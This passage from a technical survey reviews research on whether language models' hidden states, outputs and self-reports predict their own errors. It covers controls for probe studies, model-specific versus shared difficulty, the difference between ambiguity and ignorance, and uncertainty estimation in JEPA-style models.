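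The probe's lead on new subjects shows that it learned something more general than the text classifier did, but this could still be how famous the subject is. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, the probe gave its highest scores to those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Among the ones the model got wrong, one of the highest scores went to A. A. Milne's, which was ten years too late. The fourth view predicts that a wrong answer about a famous writer would get a high score.

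How well hidden states predict correctness also depends on model size. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), hidden states at the end of the prompt predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.59 and 0.64 in models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and 0.80 and 0.88 in models with 7 to 8 billion. At 8 billion parameters, they predicted correctness better than the model's confidence in its answer did.

### Controls for a probe study

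A probe can predict errors well without reading anything that the outputs or the text don't already show. A convincing study needs at least these controls:

- Surface text. Train a classifier on the words that the model read and wrote, using the same labelled examples as the probe.
- Length. Long solutions fail more often, and some count as wrong only because the model ran out of tokens.
- Difficulty. Compare right and wrong answers to the same question, or give the baseline the features that make a question hard.
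- Token confidence. Compare the probe with the best score that the outputs can provide, including P(True), because a weak baseline makes any probe look good.
- Unseen topics. Test on subjects missing from the probe's training data, so that it can't succeed by learning which subjects the model is bad at.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) averaged the difference between a model's hidden state after the right answer and after wrong ones, over 50 questions. It then scored each option in multiple-choice tests by how far its hidden state lay along this direction. On factual questions, this method beat the log-probability of the option's text by up to 32 percentage points. For judging single answers, its AUROC was 0.693, compared with 0.578 for log-probability. The choice of baseline matters when interpreting these gains.

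However, the main baseline was log-probability, which imperfectly reflects the option a model favours because it also depends on how common the option's wording is. On one factual test with Gemma-2-2B, log-probability picked the right option 44.4% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the direction. The model might have closed much of that gap if the researchers had asked it to choose among lettered options or to give P(True) for each. The comparison therefore doesn't establish whether the hidden states held more than the outputs could have shown.

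*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined several output signals into one baseline and measured how much adding hidden states improved on it. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC rose by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task that depended on whether an identifier exists in a database, it rose by only 0.002 and 0.004. That task left little room for improvement, because a reader given only the identifier already scored 0.98 for Qwen.

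*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) controlled for difficulty by giving the baseline the category of each question. Accuracy in the three categories was 62%, 33% and 20%, so knowing the category alone helps a lot in predicting whether an answer will be right. A probe on the hidden states predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline built from the prompt, a difference within the noise. In the category of obscure subjects, the probe did 2.5 points worse.

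### Difficulty and early reasoning

Probes have more hidden states to draw on when a model writes out its reasoning. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes on hidden states from the first few tokens of solutions to 1,500 maths problems. After four tokens, the probes predicted with an AUROC of 0.84 whether the final answer would be right. A baseline that used the length of the text so far and the entropy of the next token always scored far lower.

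That baseline left out difficulty. Half of the problems were easy and half were hard, and Qwen3-8B solved 85% of the easy ones and 32% of the hard ones. Knowing only which half a problem came from is therefore enough to predict success with an AUROC of 0.77. The probe scored 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half, so it detected more than the split between easy and hard. It may still have been detecting difficulty, though, because difficulty also varies within each half.

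Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested this more strictly with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same layers four times for every token. The model had to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. Kirin's probe read the first 48 tokens of solutions that had not yet stated an answer and predicted whether the eventual answer would be right. Its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence.

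Kirin then generated 1,164 new questions and added simple facts about each question to the baseline, such as prompt length and the number of proof steps. The baseline now scored 0.681 and the hidden states 0.683. Together they scored 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, but the 95% interval ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the true gain could be zero. Features of the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states did. Kirin points out that we can't determine from this what share of the probe's signal reflects difficulty.

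Comparing solutions to the same question is a cleaner test because it controls for the question's difficulty. Kirin found 73 pairs of a right and a wrong solution to the same question, and the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of them, compared with 52% for the baseline. The signal therefore reflects more than difficulty. It is also available outside the hidden states, because a simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens picked the right solution in 75% of the pairs.

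The probe succeeded mainly on pairs where the wrong solution went on to state its answer sooner than the right one. Both readers may have detected early signs of a rushed solution. On school maths problems, the probe chose the right solution in 53% of pairs, which is consistent with guessing.

Kirin also reports two mistakes that could easily affect other studies. Earlier versions of the paper probed everything before the "FINAL ANSWER" line and called the result a prediction, but a later check found that 56% of the solutions had already stated the correct conclusion by that point. The second mistake affected the correctness labels. With a limit of 224 tokens, 61% of solutions to a set of school maths problems counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94% of the solutions that gave a readable answer were correct, so many of the apparent errors had come from the shorter limit.

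### Plausible mistakes

Some of the early evidence that hidden states encode whether a statement is true came from sentences that no capable model would write. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) made most of the false statements in their dataset by random substitution, which produced sentences like "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis et al., 2025) repeated the original experiment and got nearly the same result. A small neural network trained on hidden states from the middle layer of Llama 2-7B distinguished true statements from false ones with 83% accuracy, on topics absent from its training data.

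They then replaced the false statements with new false ones to which the model assigned about the same probability as the true ones. The probe's accuracy was still 74 to 77%, so it had not relied only on false statements being less probable.

The result changed when they used the models' own answers. They asked Llama 2-7B and OPT-6.7B each trivia question ten times and kept the questions on which about half the answers were right. Probes trained on these answers were 56 to 59% accurate on average, depending on the layer and the model, compared with about 50% for guessing.

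Nearly every question had both right and wrong answers, so the probe could not use a question's difficulty to predict whether an answer was right. The same was true for Gekhman and colleagues, who found a much stronger signal. They used newer models and trained their probe mostly on questions that the model could answer, whereas Servedio and colleagues kept only questions on which the model's answers were split. Servedio and colleagues also read the hidden state at the last token, where Orgad and colleagues had found a weaker signal than at the exact answer. The low accuracy is therefore a reason not to trust probes tested on artificial falsehoods, but it doesn't prove that the states lack the information.

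### Reasoning errors that a probe misses

A good average can also hide the kinds of error that a probe fails to catch. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, had Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters solve hard maths problems. They restarted each wrong solution from many points along the way and counted how often the new continuation reached the right answer. This divided the failures into three groups:

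- In a capability gap, the model almost never succeeded, even from the start.
- In a near miss, the right answer stayed within reach throughout.
- In the remaining cases, the solution could still have succeeded until one step ruined it.

A probe trained on hidden states to predict whether the final answer was right had an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the solution backtracked, scored 0.77 for the larger model and 0.78 for the smaller. The probe's lead was smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for crediting the hidden states.

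With the larger model, the probe rated 47% of the near misses and 81% of the solutions ruined by a single step as at least 50% likely to be right. It made this mistake about as often on capability gaps as on ruined solutions. Someone relying on this probe would catch about half of the errors that another attempt might fix, but miss most of the others.

One probe's errors don't show that the hidden states lack the information needed to rank solutions correctly. In the larger model, the original probe scored a ruined solution above a near miss 76% of the time. A probe trained partly on the success rates of the restarts did so only 40% of the time, using the same hidden states. The two probes differed in several ways, so the training labels may not fully explain the improvement.

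Finding the step that ruined a solution was harder still. In half of the ruined solutions, this step came at least 70% of the way through, so Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that always guesses the same relative position. For the smaller model, a probe trained to find the step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. An average of several such probes beat it in one of two versions, which suggests that the states hold a little information about the step. The researchers suspect that noisy labels hid more of this information, because they had located each step from only 4 to 16 restarts per point.

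## Whether the signal is about the model itself and carries over to new subjects

A probe that predicts a language model's errors may have learned which questions are hard for language models in general. An experienced teacher can similarly predict fairly well which exam questions a new student will get wrong, without knowing anything about the student, because hard questions are hard for nearly everyone. If the probe works this way, another model's hidden states would predict the errors just as well.

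A probe that detects only the difficulty that models share would still be useful for catching errors. But it doesn't show that the hidden states record the model's own ignorance, which depends on what that particular model has failed to learn.

### Predicting another model's errors

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether each of the two would answer exam questions correctly. When the predictor could see the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers. Qwen knew more of the material, which probably made it better at checking. When the predictor saw only the question, the two did about equally well. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. But Llama got about 78% of the questions right, so always predicting success would have worked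 about as well, which weakens the comparison.

In another, more convincing experiment, they trained a small model on past answers, each marked right or wrong, from eight models, and trained another copy of it on answers from Gemma3-27B alone. The first predicted Gemma's errors with an AUROC of 0.865 and the second with 0.811, so other models' successes and failures helped predict Gemma's. Such predictors carried over well to models they had not been trained on, but less well to new datasets.

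In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer each question in six test sets, yes or no. On factual questions, the models' confidence mostly followed one shared scale of difficulty, and the models differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said no. The average of all the models' judgements usually predicted a model's errors better than that model's own judgement did, even when Moran and Whiting asked the model 20 times. For Claude 3 Haiku on general-knowledge questions, the average had an AUROC of 0.75 and the model's own judgement had 0.62.

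The shared scale predicted performance poorly on questions where the models differed. On the general-knowledge set, the models' shared confidence had a correlation of 0.59 with their shared performance. This fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting left out the questions on which nearly all the models had the same result or gave the same judgement. When one model said it could answer a question and another said it couldn't, the first was hardly more likely to be right, provided the two were about equally accurate overall. Moran and Whiting read the replies and found that mathematics had appeared to be an exception because models trained to reason had often solved the problem before saying whether they could, so their confidence came from the attempt.

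### Questions on which models disagree

A model's statements about itself may leave out much of what its hidden states contain, so Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, compared probes on the hidden states of three models of similar size, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They recorded each model's state at every fifth layer, at the last token of a question, before any answer. To predict Llama's errors, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's states and others on the states of Gemma, Qwen and an embedding model, which turns text into vectors but does not answer questions. They trained all these probes on the same labels, which recorded whether Llama had answered each question correctly.

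Over all the questions, a model's own states offered little advantage in predicting its errors. For Llama and Qwen, the best probe on another model's states did about as well as the probe on the model's own states, or slightly better. Gemma's own states were better by about 0.02 on factual questions. But Gemma's states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models' errors, which suggests that they represent questions better in general.

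Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was masking a private signal. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 77 to 83% of the questions in the three factual datasets, and on 72 and 82% in the two sets of maths problems. Suppose two models, Gemma and Llama, agree in this way on 80% of questions, and Gemma's states show perfectly whether Gemma will succeed but contain nothing about Llama. A probe on Gemma's states could then predict Llama's success correctly on that 80% of questions, but would be wrong on the other 20%.

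The researchers therefore kept the probes they had trained on all the questions, but tested them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Training only on those questions would have let a probe learn to predict the opposite of the other model's result. The table gives the AUROC of the probe on the model's own states minus the AUROC of the best outside probe, averaged over layers. The last two columns show the results for the maths problems.

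| Model whose errors the probes predict | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH | GSM1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 | −0.010 | −0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.020 | −0.011 | 0.012 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 | −0.004 | −0.060 |

All nine differences on factual questions were statistically significant, and replacing the linear probe with a small neural network gave a similar pattern. The paper reports an advantage of about 5%, measured as a share of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gain of 0.034 closed 6.8% of that distance, which implies scores of about 0.50 for the outside probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own. The private signal is real but very weak, at least in this form. These results average over layers, which understates the signal somewhat. When the best layers are compared,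 the advantage for Gemma on TriviaQA is 0.081, even with the much larger Qwen-3-32B among the outside models.

The advantage was absent in the early layers, became reliable about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, and then tended to grow with depth. This fits the earlier account of factual recall, in which the middle layers carry stored facts from a name to the last token. Different models have stored different facts, so a state that reflects what a model has retrieved should be more informative about that model than about others.

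The test may be flawed because it uses questions on which Gemma and Llama disagree. This puts a probe that uses Gemma's success as a stand-in for Llama's at a disadvantage, so a probe on Llama's states could do better without holding any private information. Ashuach and colleagues point out that the outside probes lost more accuracy on these questions than the models' own probes did, but this disadvantage would also produce that difference. The embedding model is a better check because it has no successes of its own that a probe could use as a stand-in. Probes on the models' own states also did better than probes on the embedding model on factual questions.

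For mathematics, Ashuach and colleagues suggest that difficulty depends on the structure of the problem, which any model can detect. The timing of the probes may also matter, because they read each model's state before it wrote anything, and a model could write up to 2,048 tokens of working on a maths problem but only 32 tokens on a factual question. If Nakkiran and colleagues are right that a model can't foresee where a long chain of reasoning will lead, the state may have held little private information at that point. The results on GSM1K are also noisy, because each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of its problems.

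Familiarity probably accounts for much of what these probes detect. When the researchers reduced each factual question to its names and nouns, probes on the resulting states kept 54 to 75% of their lead over chance. They ran this test on the full set of questions, so it doesn't show what causes the small private advantage. Familiarity could explain that too, since one model may have seen a name more often than another.

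### A model that always gives the same wrong answer

A signal can be specific to a model and still be about something other than whether the model is right. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. Define the model's accuracy on this question as the probability it gives to Canberra, and its answer consistency as

C = 1 − H / log M

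where H is the entropy of its probabilities over the options and M is the number of options. C is 1 when the model always picks the same option and 0 when it picks at random.

| Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 0 |

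When asked for the capital of Australia, a model that always answers "Sydney" is as consistent as one that always answers "Canberra", but its accuracy is 0. Suppose a probe can read only consistency, and the model is right on 80% of the questions where it always picks the same option. Predicting 0.8 for all of those questions then minimizes the squared error. That estimate is reasonable overall, but it is off by 0.8 on the question about Australia. The probe should also rarely predict less than 0.25, the accuracy of guessing at random among four options.

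Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, found much the same pattern in real models. They trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic before answering, and held out whole topics for testing. The training adjusted a small set of added weights and a linear probe at the end of the network. An unchanged copy of each model answered the questions, so this training could not alter the answers.

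The models' confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the test topics before training and 0.73 after. But the models had to write their confidence as a percentage before training, while the researchers read it from the probe afterward, so some of the gain may come from no longer relying on written percentages. Those percentages may also have been worse because the prompts lacked the chat format that several of the models were trained on.

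For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, a plot of confidence against accuracy was U-shaped. Confidence was high, and about right, where the model gave nearly all its probability to the correct option. It was lower at intermediate accuracy and rose again where accuracy was close to zero, because the model was reliably choosing a wrong option. Confidence never fell below 25%, the level of guessing, although accuracy on many questions did. Confidence rose almost linearly with consistency, and its correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy.

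### Near the training questions and far from them

The pattern reversed when the same model was trained and tested on arithmetic. Its confidence then had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Yax and colleagues attribute this to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The test used one difficulty level of arithmetic, and the training included both easier and harder levels. The medical test, by contrast, used fields absent from training, such as ophthalmology.

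Two further results support this explanation. When tested on medicine or academic subjects, models trained on arithmetic gave confidence that followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Also, the farther a test question was from its 100 most similar training questions, the more confidence shifted from accuracy toward consistency. The correlation between distance and this shift was 0.49, so distance explains only part of it.

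The two abilities also emerged at different times. On medical and academic questions, the models' confidence first came to follow consistency on both the training and test topics. With more training, it followed accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency on the test topics. The models had apparently learned how well they did on particular questions, as an outsider could by recording their results.

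A probe at the end of the network might pick up consistency only because it is close to the output. To rule this out, Yax and colleagues repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network. Its average correlation with accuracy on the test topics fell to 0.55. On medical and academic questions, confidence still followed consistency more closely than accuracy, and by about the same margin. On arithmetic, where confidence had followed accuracy more closely, that difference largely disappeared. So information about how concentrated the answer will be is available well before the output, as Nakkiran and colleagues' theory requires.

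This result may also explain why some probes work on new subjects. A probe that has learned how consistent a model's answers are will be useful on any subject where consistent answers tend to be right, though it will still miss consistent errors. Yax and colleagues studied only fairly small models answering multiple-choice questions without written reasoning. Unlike Ashuach and colleagues, they didn't train probes on other models' states, so some of the consistency signal could reflect which questions every model answers inconsistently.

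### Kinds of task that a model is bad at

A model might be unable to predict which individual questions it will get wrong but still have information about which subjects it is weak in. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested this on 27 open and 6 proprietary models that answer questions about images, using 13 kinds of task, such as counting objects or reading text. Before a model answered any test questions, the researchers described a kind of task to it, showed it two examples and asked how many of 100 such questions it would get right.

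The open models predicted an average accuracy of 84% but reached 72%. Kim and Moon also compared pairs of task types, giving more weight to pairs with a larger gap in accuracy. The models' predictions identified the harder type in only 52% of cases, while the average accuracy of the other models identified it in 94%. GLM-4.6V-Flash, a typical model, predicted that it would score 80% on spatial relations and 82% on visual maths, but it scored 88% and 52%.

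The same tasks are hard for most models, so the researchers also needed a score that ignored shared difficulty. They used the other models' average accuracy to predict a model's accuracy on each kind of task, and recorded how far the model was above or below that prediction. GLM-4.6V-Flash, for example, did better than predicted at finding small details in large images and worse at visual maths. The researchers did the same for the model's confidence and computed the correlation between the two sets of deviations, which is 0 if confidence only follows shared difficulty.

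| Signal | Average score for open models |
|---|---|
| Stated prediction before solving | 0.12 |
| Stated confidence after each answer | 0.13 |
| Probability of its own answers, five questions per kind | 0.26 |
| Probability of its own answers, all questions | 0.36 |
| Other models' answer probabilities | −0.01 |

Stated predictions did not score reliably above zero. The probability a model gave its own answers did reflect its particular weaknesses, even without marked answers. This signal wasn't a property of the questions, because another model's probabilities on the same questions scored about zero. The pattern was the same in both proprietary models whose probabilities are available. Across all the questions, GPT-6 Luna's answer probability scored 0.78 and its stated predictions scored −0.03.

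Kim and Moon also trained linear probes on three models' hidden states from before the models began solving. The scores across task types were −0.38, −0.24 and 0.22, none reliably above zero. This is weak evidence that the information was missing, because the probes had only about 23 task types to learn from. Ashuach and colleagues found only a small advantage even with thousands of factual questions.

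Fine-tuning three models to predict their accuracy on different types of task taught them roughly how accurate they were overall, including on types left out of the training. It didn't teach them which of the left-out types they were particularly bad at. When Kim and Moon trained a model on another model's results, its predictions moved towards the other model's overall accuracy.

Answer probability is not yet very useful for deciding which kinds of task to hand over to a stronger system. On a scale where a random order scores 0 and the best order scores 1, ranking the kinds of task by answer probability scored 0.22, while ranking them by the other models' average accuracy scored 0.84. Answer probability identifies what is unusual about a model, but this decision depends more on which kinds of task are hard for models in general.

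How much a model could learn about itself in particular depends on how much it differs from others. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, estimated this for nine tests of behaviour. For each test, they computed the correlation r between a model's results across situations and the average results of other models. They also estimated c, the correlation that a perfect predictor could reach despite noise in the measurements. The share of the reliable variation that is specific to the model is then

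1 − (r/c)²

If r is 0.83 and c is 0.85, the share is 0.05. The estimated share for accuracy by exam subject was about 0.04, so the models largely did poorly on the same subjects. For how often agents violated a policy, the estimate was about 0.97.

The low figure for accuracy is consistent with two models disagreeing on about a fifth of individual questions, because each subject's accuracy is an average over many questions, and a model's extra errors on some can offset its extra successes on others. The share of variation specific to each model also depends on the tasks. In Kim and Moon's data, after removing each model's overall level, roughly 30% of the variation across kinds of visual task was not shared between models, though a little of that was noise.

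Blandfort and Pawar then asked 12 models (counting versions with and without reasoning separately) to predict their own behaviour. Even when the models could see the exact test items, their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.24 with what they did. The correlation was 0.28 when the same models were asked about "capable AI agents in general", and 0.35 when each model's behaviour was compared with the average of other models' predictions about themselves. A model's predictions about itself were therefore no better a guide to its behaviour than other models' predictions about themselves.

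A lack of individual differences can't be the whole explanation. Behaviour varied most between models on the two tests of agents that use tools and talk to users, yet the models' predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour on those tests at only 0.11 and 0.22. Behaviour on those tests is also harder to predict, because the models saw only the opening of a long interaction.

Fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour improved some narrow predictions. But the training also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before training.

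## Whether a model can tell ambiguity from ignorance

Suppose one coin is fair and a trick coin is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed. Someone who knows only this will give heads a probability of 0.5 for either coin. For the fair coin, the 0.5 reflects ambiguity, because knowing more about the coin wouldn't improve the prediction. The uncertainty about the trick coin comes from ignorance, and a single toss would remove it by showing which kind of coin it is. Self-evaluation based only on the 0.5 can't distinguish the two cases.

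The fair coin lands heads on both of two tosses with probability 0.25, while the trick coin does so with probability 0.5 because its second toss always repeats its first. A network can treat the coins alike without predicting any worse if it has to predict only one toss, but not if it has to predict both together.

### Training on pairs of answers

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, built a training method on the difference between ambiguity and ignorance. Each training input comes with two independent answers, for instance from two people who labelled the same photograph. The model predicts one answer from the input alone, then predicts the other after seeing the first. If seeing one answer changes the model's prediction of the other, the model had something left to learn about the input, just as a student who gains from looking at a neighbour's exam paper didn't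 fully know the material.

For an answer y, the method computes

V(y) = p(y) · [p(y | y) − p(y)]

where p(y) is the model's ordinary probability for y, and p(y | y) is its probability for y after it has already seen y once. For heads on the fair coin, V is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. On the trick coin, it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. The trick coin's true probability of heads is either 0 or 1, so the prediction is off by 0.5, and 0.5² is also 0.25. Johnson and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, V is the average squared gap between the predicted and the true probability, over all the inputs that the model can't distinguish.

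The test used CIFAR-10H, for which more than 50 people labelled each photograph in the CIFAR-10 test set, so the share of people who choose each label is known fairly precisely. A harder version added classes and scrambled the middle of each image. The table compares each method's predicted squared gap with the actual squared gap.

| Method | Standard, predicted | Standard, actual | Harder, predicted | Harder, actual |
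|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| SNGP trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its estimate of that error didn't change, presumably because all eight networks failed in similar ways. Training SNGP on pairs brought its estimates close to the truth, and its accuracy on the standard version stayed at 94.9%.

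The method also works on text, though less cleanly. Johnson and colleagues trained a small transformer to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with a randomly chosen true statement, for example that the digit is even. Any one statement has a low probability, even if the model can predict the digit. The ratio p(y)/p(y | y) corrects for this. It is 1 for the fair coin and 0.5 for the trick coin. For a calibrated model, 1 minus the average ratio is an upper limit on the share of answers that could never be right.

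The transformer's false statements mostly stayed within that limit. Filtering by the ratio left a similar or smaller number of false statements than filtering by probability or by agreement between samples. But the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. In rare cases it reached 10,000 or more, usually because the first answer was garbled.

### Why one label per input is not enough

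The need for two answers is a limitation, and Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, explain why a better method can't avoid it. Suppose a model can't tell a large set of X-rays apart and gives each patient a 50% chance of needing a cast. Every scan could be ambiguous, or half of the patients could clearly need a cast while the other half clearly don't. With one label per scan, half the labels are "yes" in both cases. If two doctors label each scan, they disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear ones. But a second label doesn't exist for outcomes that happen only once, such as whether a patient recovers.

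Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea from two labels to any number k. Their predictor outputs a mixture of possible distributions p, with average p̄, and they split its total uncertainty into two parts:

H(p̄) = E[H(p)] + (H(p̄) − E[H(p)])

The first part estimates ambiguity and the remainder estimates ignorance. The total is 1 bit for both coins, all of it ambiguity for the fair coin and all of it ignorance for the trick coin. If the predicted mixture matches the real mixture of cases that receive the same prediction, the ambiguity estimate is right on average over those cases. The error in this match shrinks like 1/√k as k, the number of labels per image, grows. But one of the methods for achieving the match needs a number of examples that grows like the number of classes to the power k. With ten classes, each additional label per image multiplies the number of examples needed by about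 ten.

A weaker test needs only one label per input. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) calls a model that predicts a distribution over probabilities "epistemically calibrated" if, among all inputs that receive the same distribution, the outcome's frequency matches the distribution's mean. This test detects a model whose means are right overall but wrong for its more uncertain predictions. It doesn't check whether the uncertainty itself is right. A model that treated the fair coin's probability as unknown and the trick coin's as exactly 0.5 would pass, because both coins land heads half the time.

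### Losses that reward false certainty

Many methods nevertheless train a network to estimate its ignorance from one label per input. The network outputs a distribution Q over possible probabilities, which should be wide when the network has little evidence and narrow when it has a lot. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) shows that the usual losses don't produce this behaviour.

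One common way to compute the loss is to draw probabilities from Q, score each against the observed label, and average the scores. Suppose a learner has seen one head and one tail, too few tosses to be sure of the coin's bias. If it reports that the probability of heads is certainly 0.5, its average log loss on those tosses is 1 bit. If it spreads Q evenly between 0 and 1, the loss is 1.44 bits. For any convex loss, such as log loss or squared error, replacing Q with its mean never increases the loss. The learner can therefore minimize its loss by reporting a single probability with certainty, however few tosses it has seen.

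The standard remedy adds a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving Q away from an even spread. The reported uncertainty then depends on λ. In a simulation with 100,000 tosses of a fair coin, Bengs and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 1 into 1,000 steps. The entropy of Q matched that of an even spread over about 3 steps when λ was 0.1 and about 29 steps when λ was 10. The results were nearly the same for a coin that lands heads 5% of the time, although 100,000 tosses determine that coin's probability more than twice as precisely.

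A short argument shows that no other choice of loss would solve the problem. Let the learner's true belief be Q, with mean p̄, and let it report R. If a loss L compares the report with one outcome y, the learner expects to lose

Σ p̄(y) L(R, y)

summed over the outcomes. Only the mean of the belief appears in this sum. The beliefs about the two coins have the same mean, so every report has the same expected loss for both, and whichever report is best for one is best for the other. No loss of this kind can make the honest report the only best choice for both coins.

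This argument assumes only that the loss scores each report against a single outcome. The 2022 theorems also require a convex loss and, with the penalty, a λ that is either small enough or large enough, so they may not cover some values in between.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, tried to show that no reasonable loss makes honesty a best choice, even one of several. For classification, their theorem covers continuous losses that are always lower for the report with the higher mean probability for what happened, and a class of losses that favour flatter reports. They acknowledge that some losses meet neither condition. The theorem also seems slightly too strong. With two classes, the squared error of the report's mean meets the first condition, yet an honest report minimizes it. But every dishonest report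 with the same mean also minimizes it, so this loss gives no incentive to admit ignorance.

Bengs and colleagues conclude that a learner needs a prior, an assumption about which probabilities are plausible before it sees any data. Pair training offers an alternative because, with two outcomes, the expected loss depends on the average of p(y₁)p(y₂), which differs between the coins. However, it measures the ignorance that comes from failing to distinguish inputs, and doesn't directly reward a model for expressing uncertainty when it has learned from only a few examples. On the small CIFAR-10H training set, the pair models sometimes overfitted and produced negative values of V, which are impossible for a variance, and Johnson and colleagues had to add a penalty against them.

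Ordinary text already contains some pairs, because one hidden fact can affect several tokens in a document. The loss on the later tokens then depends on what the model inferred from the earlier ones, which is why transformers learned belief states. A fact that affects only one token gives the model a single outcome rather than a pair.

### Squared error in representation space

Image JEPAs usually show even less about uncertainty in their outputs, because they predict a single vector and are trained with squared error. Suppose the target is −1 or +1 with equal chance. A prediction a has an expected squared error of ½(a − 1)² + ½(a + 1)² = a² + 1, which is lowest at a = 0. If the target is certain to be 0, the best prediction is also 0. The expected error is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, but the network doesn't output this error, and at test time it has no target to compute it from.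 In the first case, 0 isn't a possible target either. Huang (2026), in *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, points out that such averages can fall in regions where no typical representation lies.

The encoder can make matters worse because it also produces the target and can reduce the error by leaving out whatever the context can't predict. The distinction between −1 and +1 might then disappear from the target as well. JEPA's designers want the encoder to leave out irrelevant detail, such as the movement of leaves, but the loss doesn't distinguish such detail from an important outcome that is uncertain.

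Several variants from 2026 predict a distribution instead. A Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 differs from a certain 0, but it doesn't show whether the target has several distinct outcomes or is usually close to 0. Huang therefore uses a mixture of Gaussians, which can place a separate Gaussian on each outcome. Huang reports that such mixtures recovered the structure of synthetic data in which one context fits several targets.

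*VJEPA* (Huang, 2026), which is not the video model V-JEPA, trains a network to predict a distribution over future representations. In a toy "noisy TV" environment with large random distractions, VJEPA filtered out the distractions, while models that had to reconstruct the observations did not. This tests whether a model can ignore noise, and a model could pass even if its uncertainty estimates were inaccurate.

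*Var-JEPA* (Gögl and Yau, 2026) makes both the encoders and the predictor output Gaussians, and adds decoders that reconstruct the context and the target. In its simulation, each context came from one of two clusters, and the target also depended on a random factor that the context didn't reveal. A probe on the context representation identified the cluster 99.6% of the time. Without the reconstruction terms, its accuracy was 57.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulation results describe what the representations contained and how they were distributed, but they don't compare the predicted spread with the spread that the random factor caused, which would be the direct test of ambiguity.

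Gögl and Yau also used the spread of the representations to decide which cases to skip. For a simple network trained on these representations, skipping the half with the widest spread raised accuracy on the remaining cases from 85.2% to 92.1% for census data and from 67.9% to 70.6% for types of forest. With another network, accuracy on the forest data didn't improve. The spread often helps to find errors, but it can be wide either because a case is ambiguous or because the model has learned little about cases like it.

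In 2023, the URL benchmark (for Uncertainty-aware Representation Learning) tested how well uncertainty estimates that pretrained image networks learned on ImageNet carry over to new datasets. Like the later work, it mainly measured whether an estimate predicted mistakes, whatever their cause. Estimates based on the representation itself, or trained to predict errors directly, did better than those based on ImageNet class probabilities, but reliable transfer remained an open problem.

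### Ambiguous questions and wrong answers

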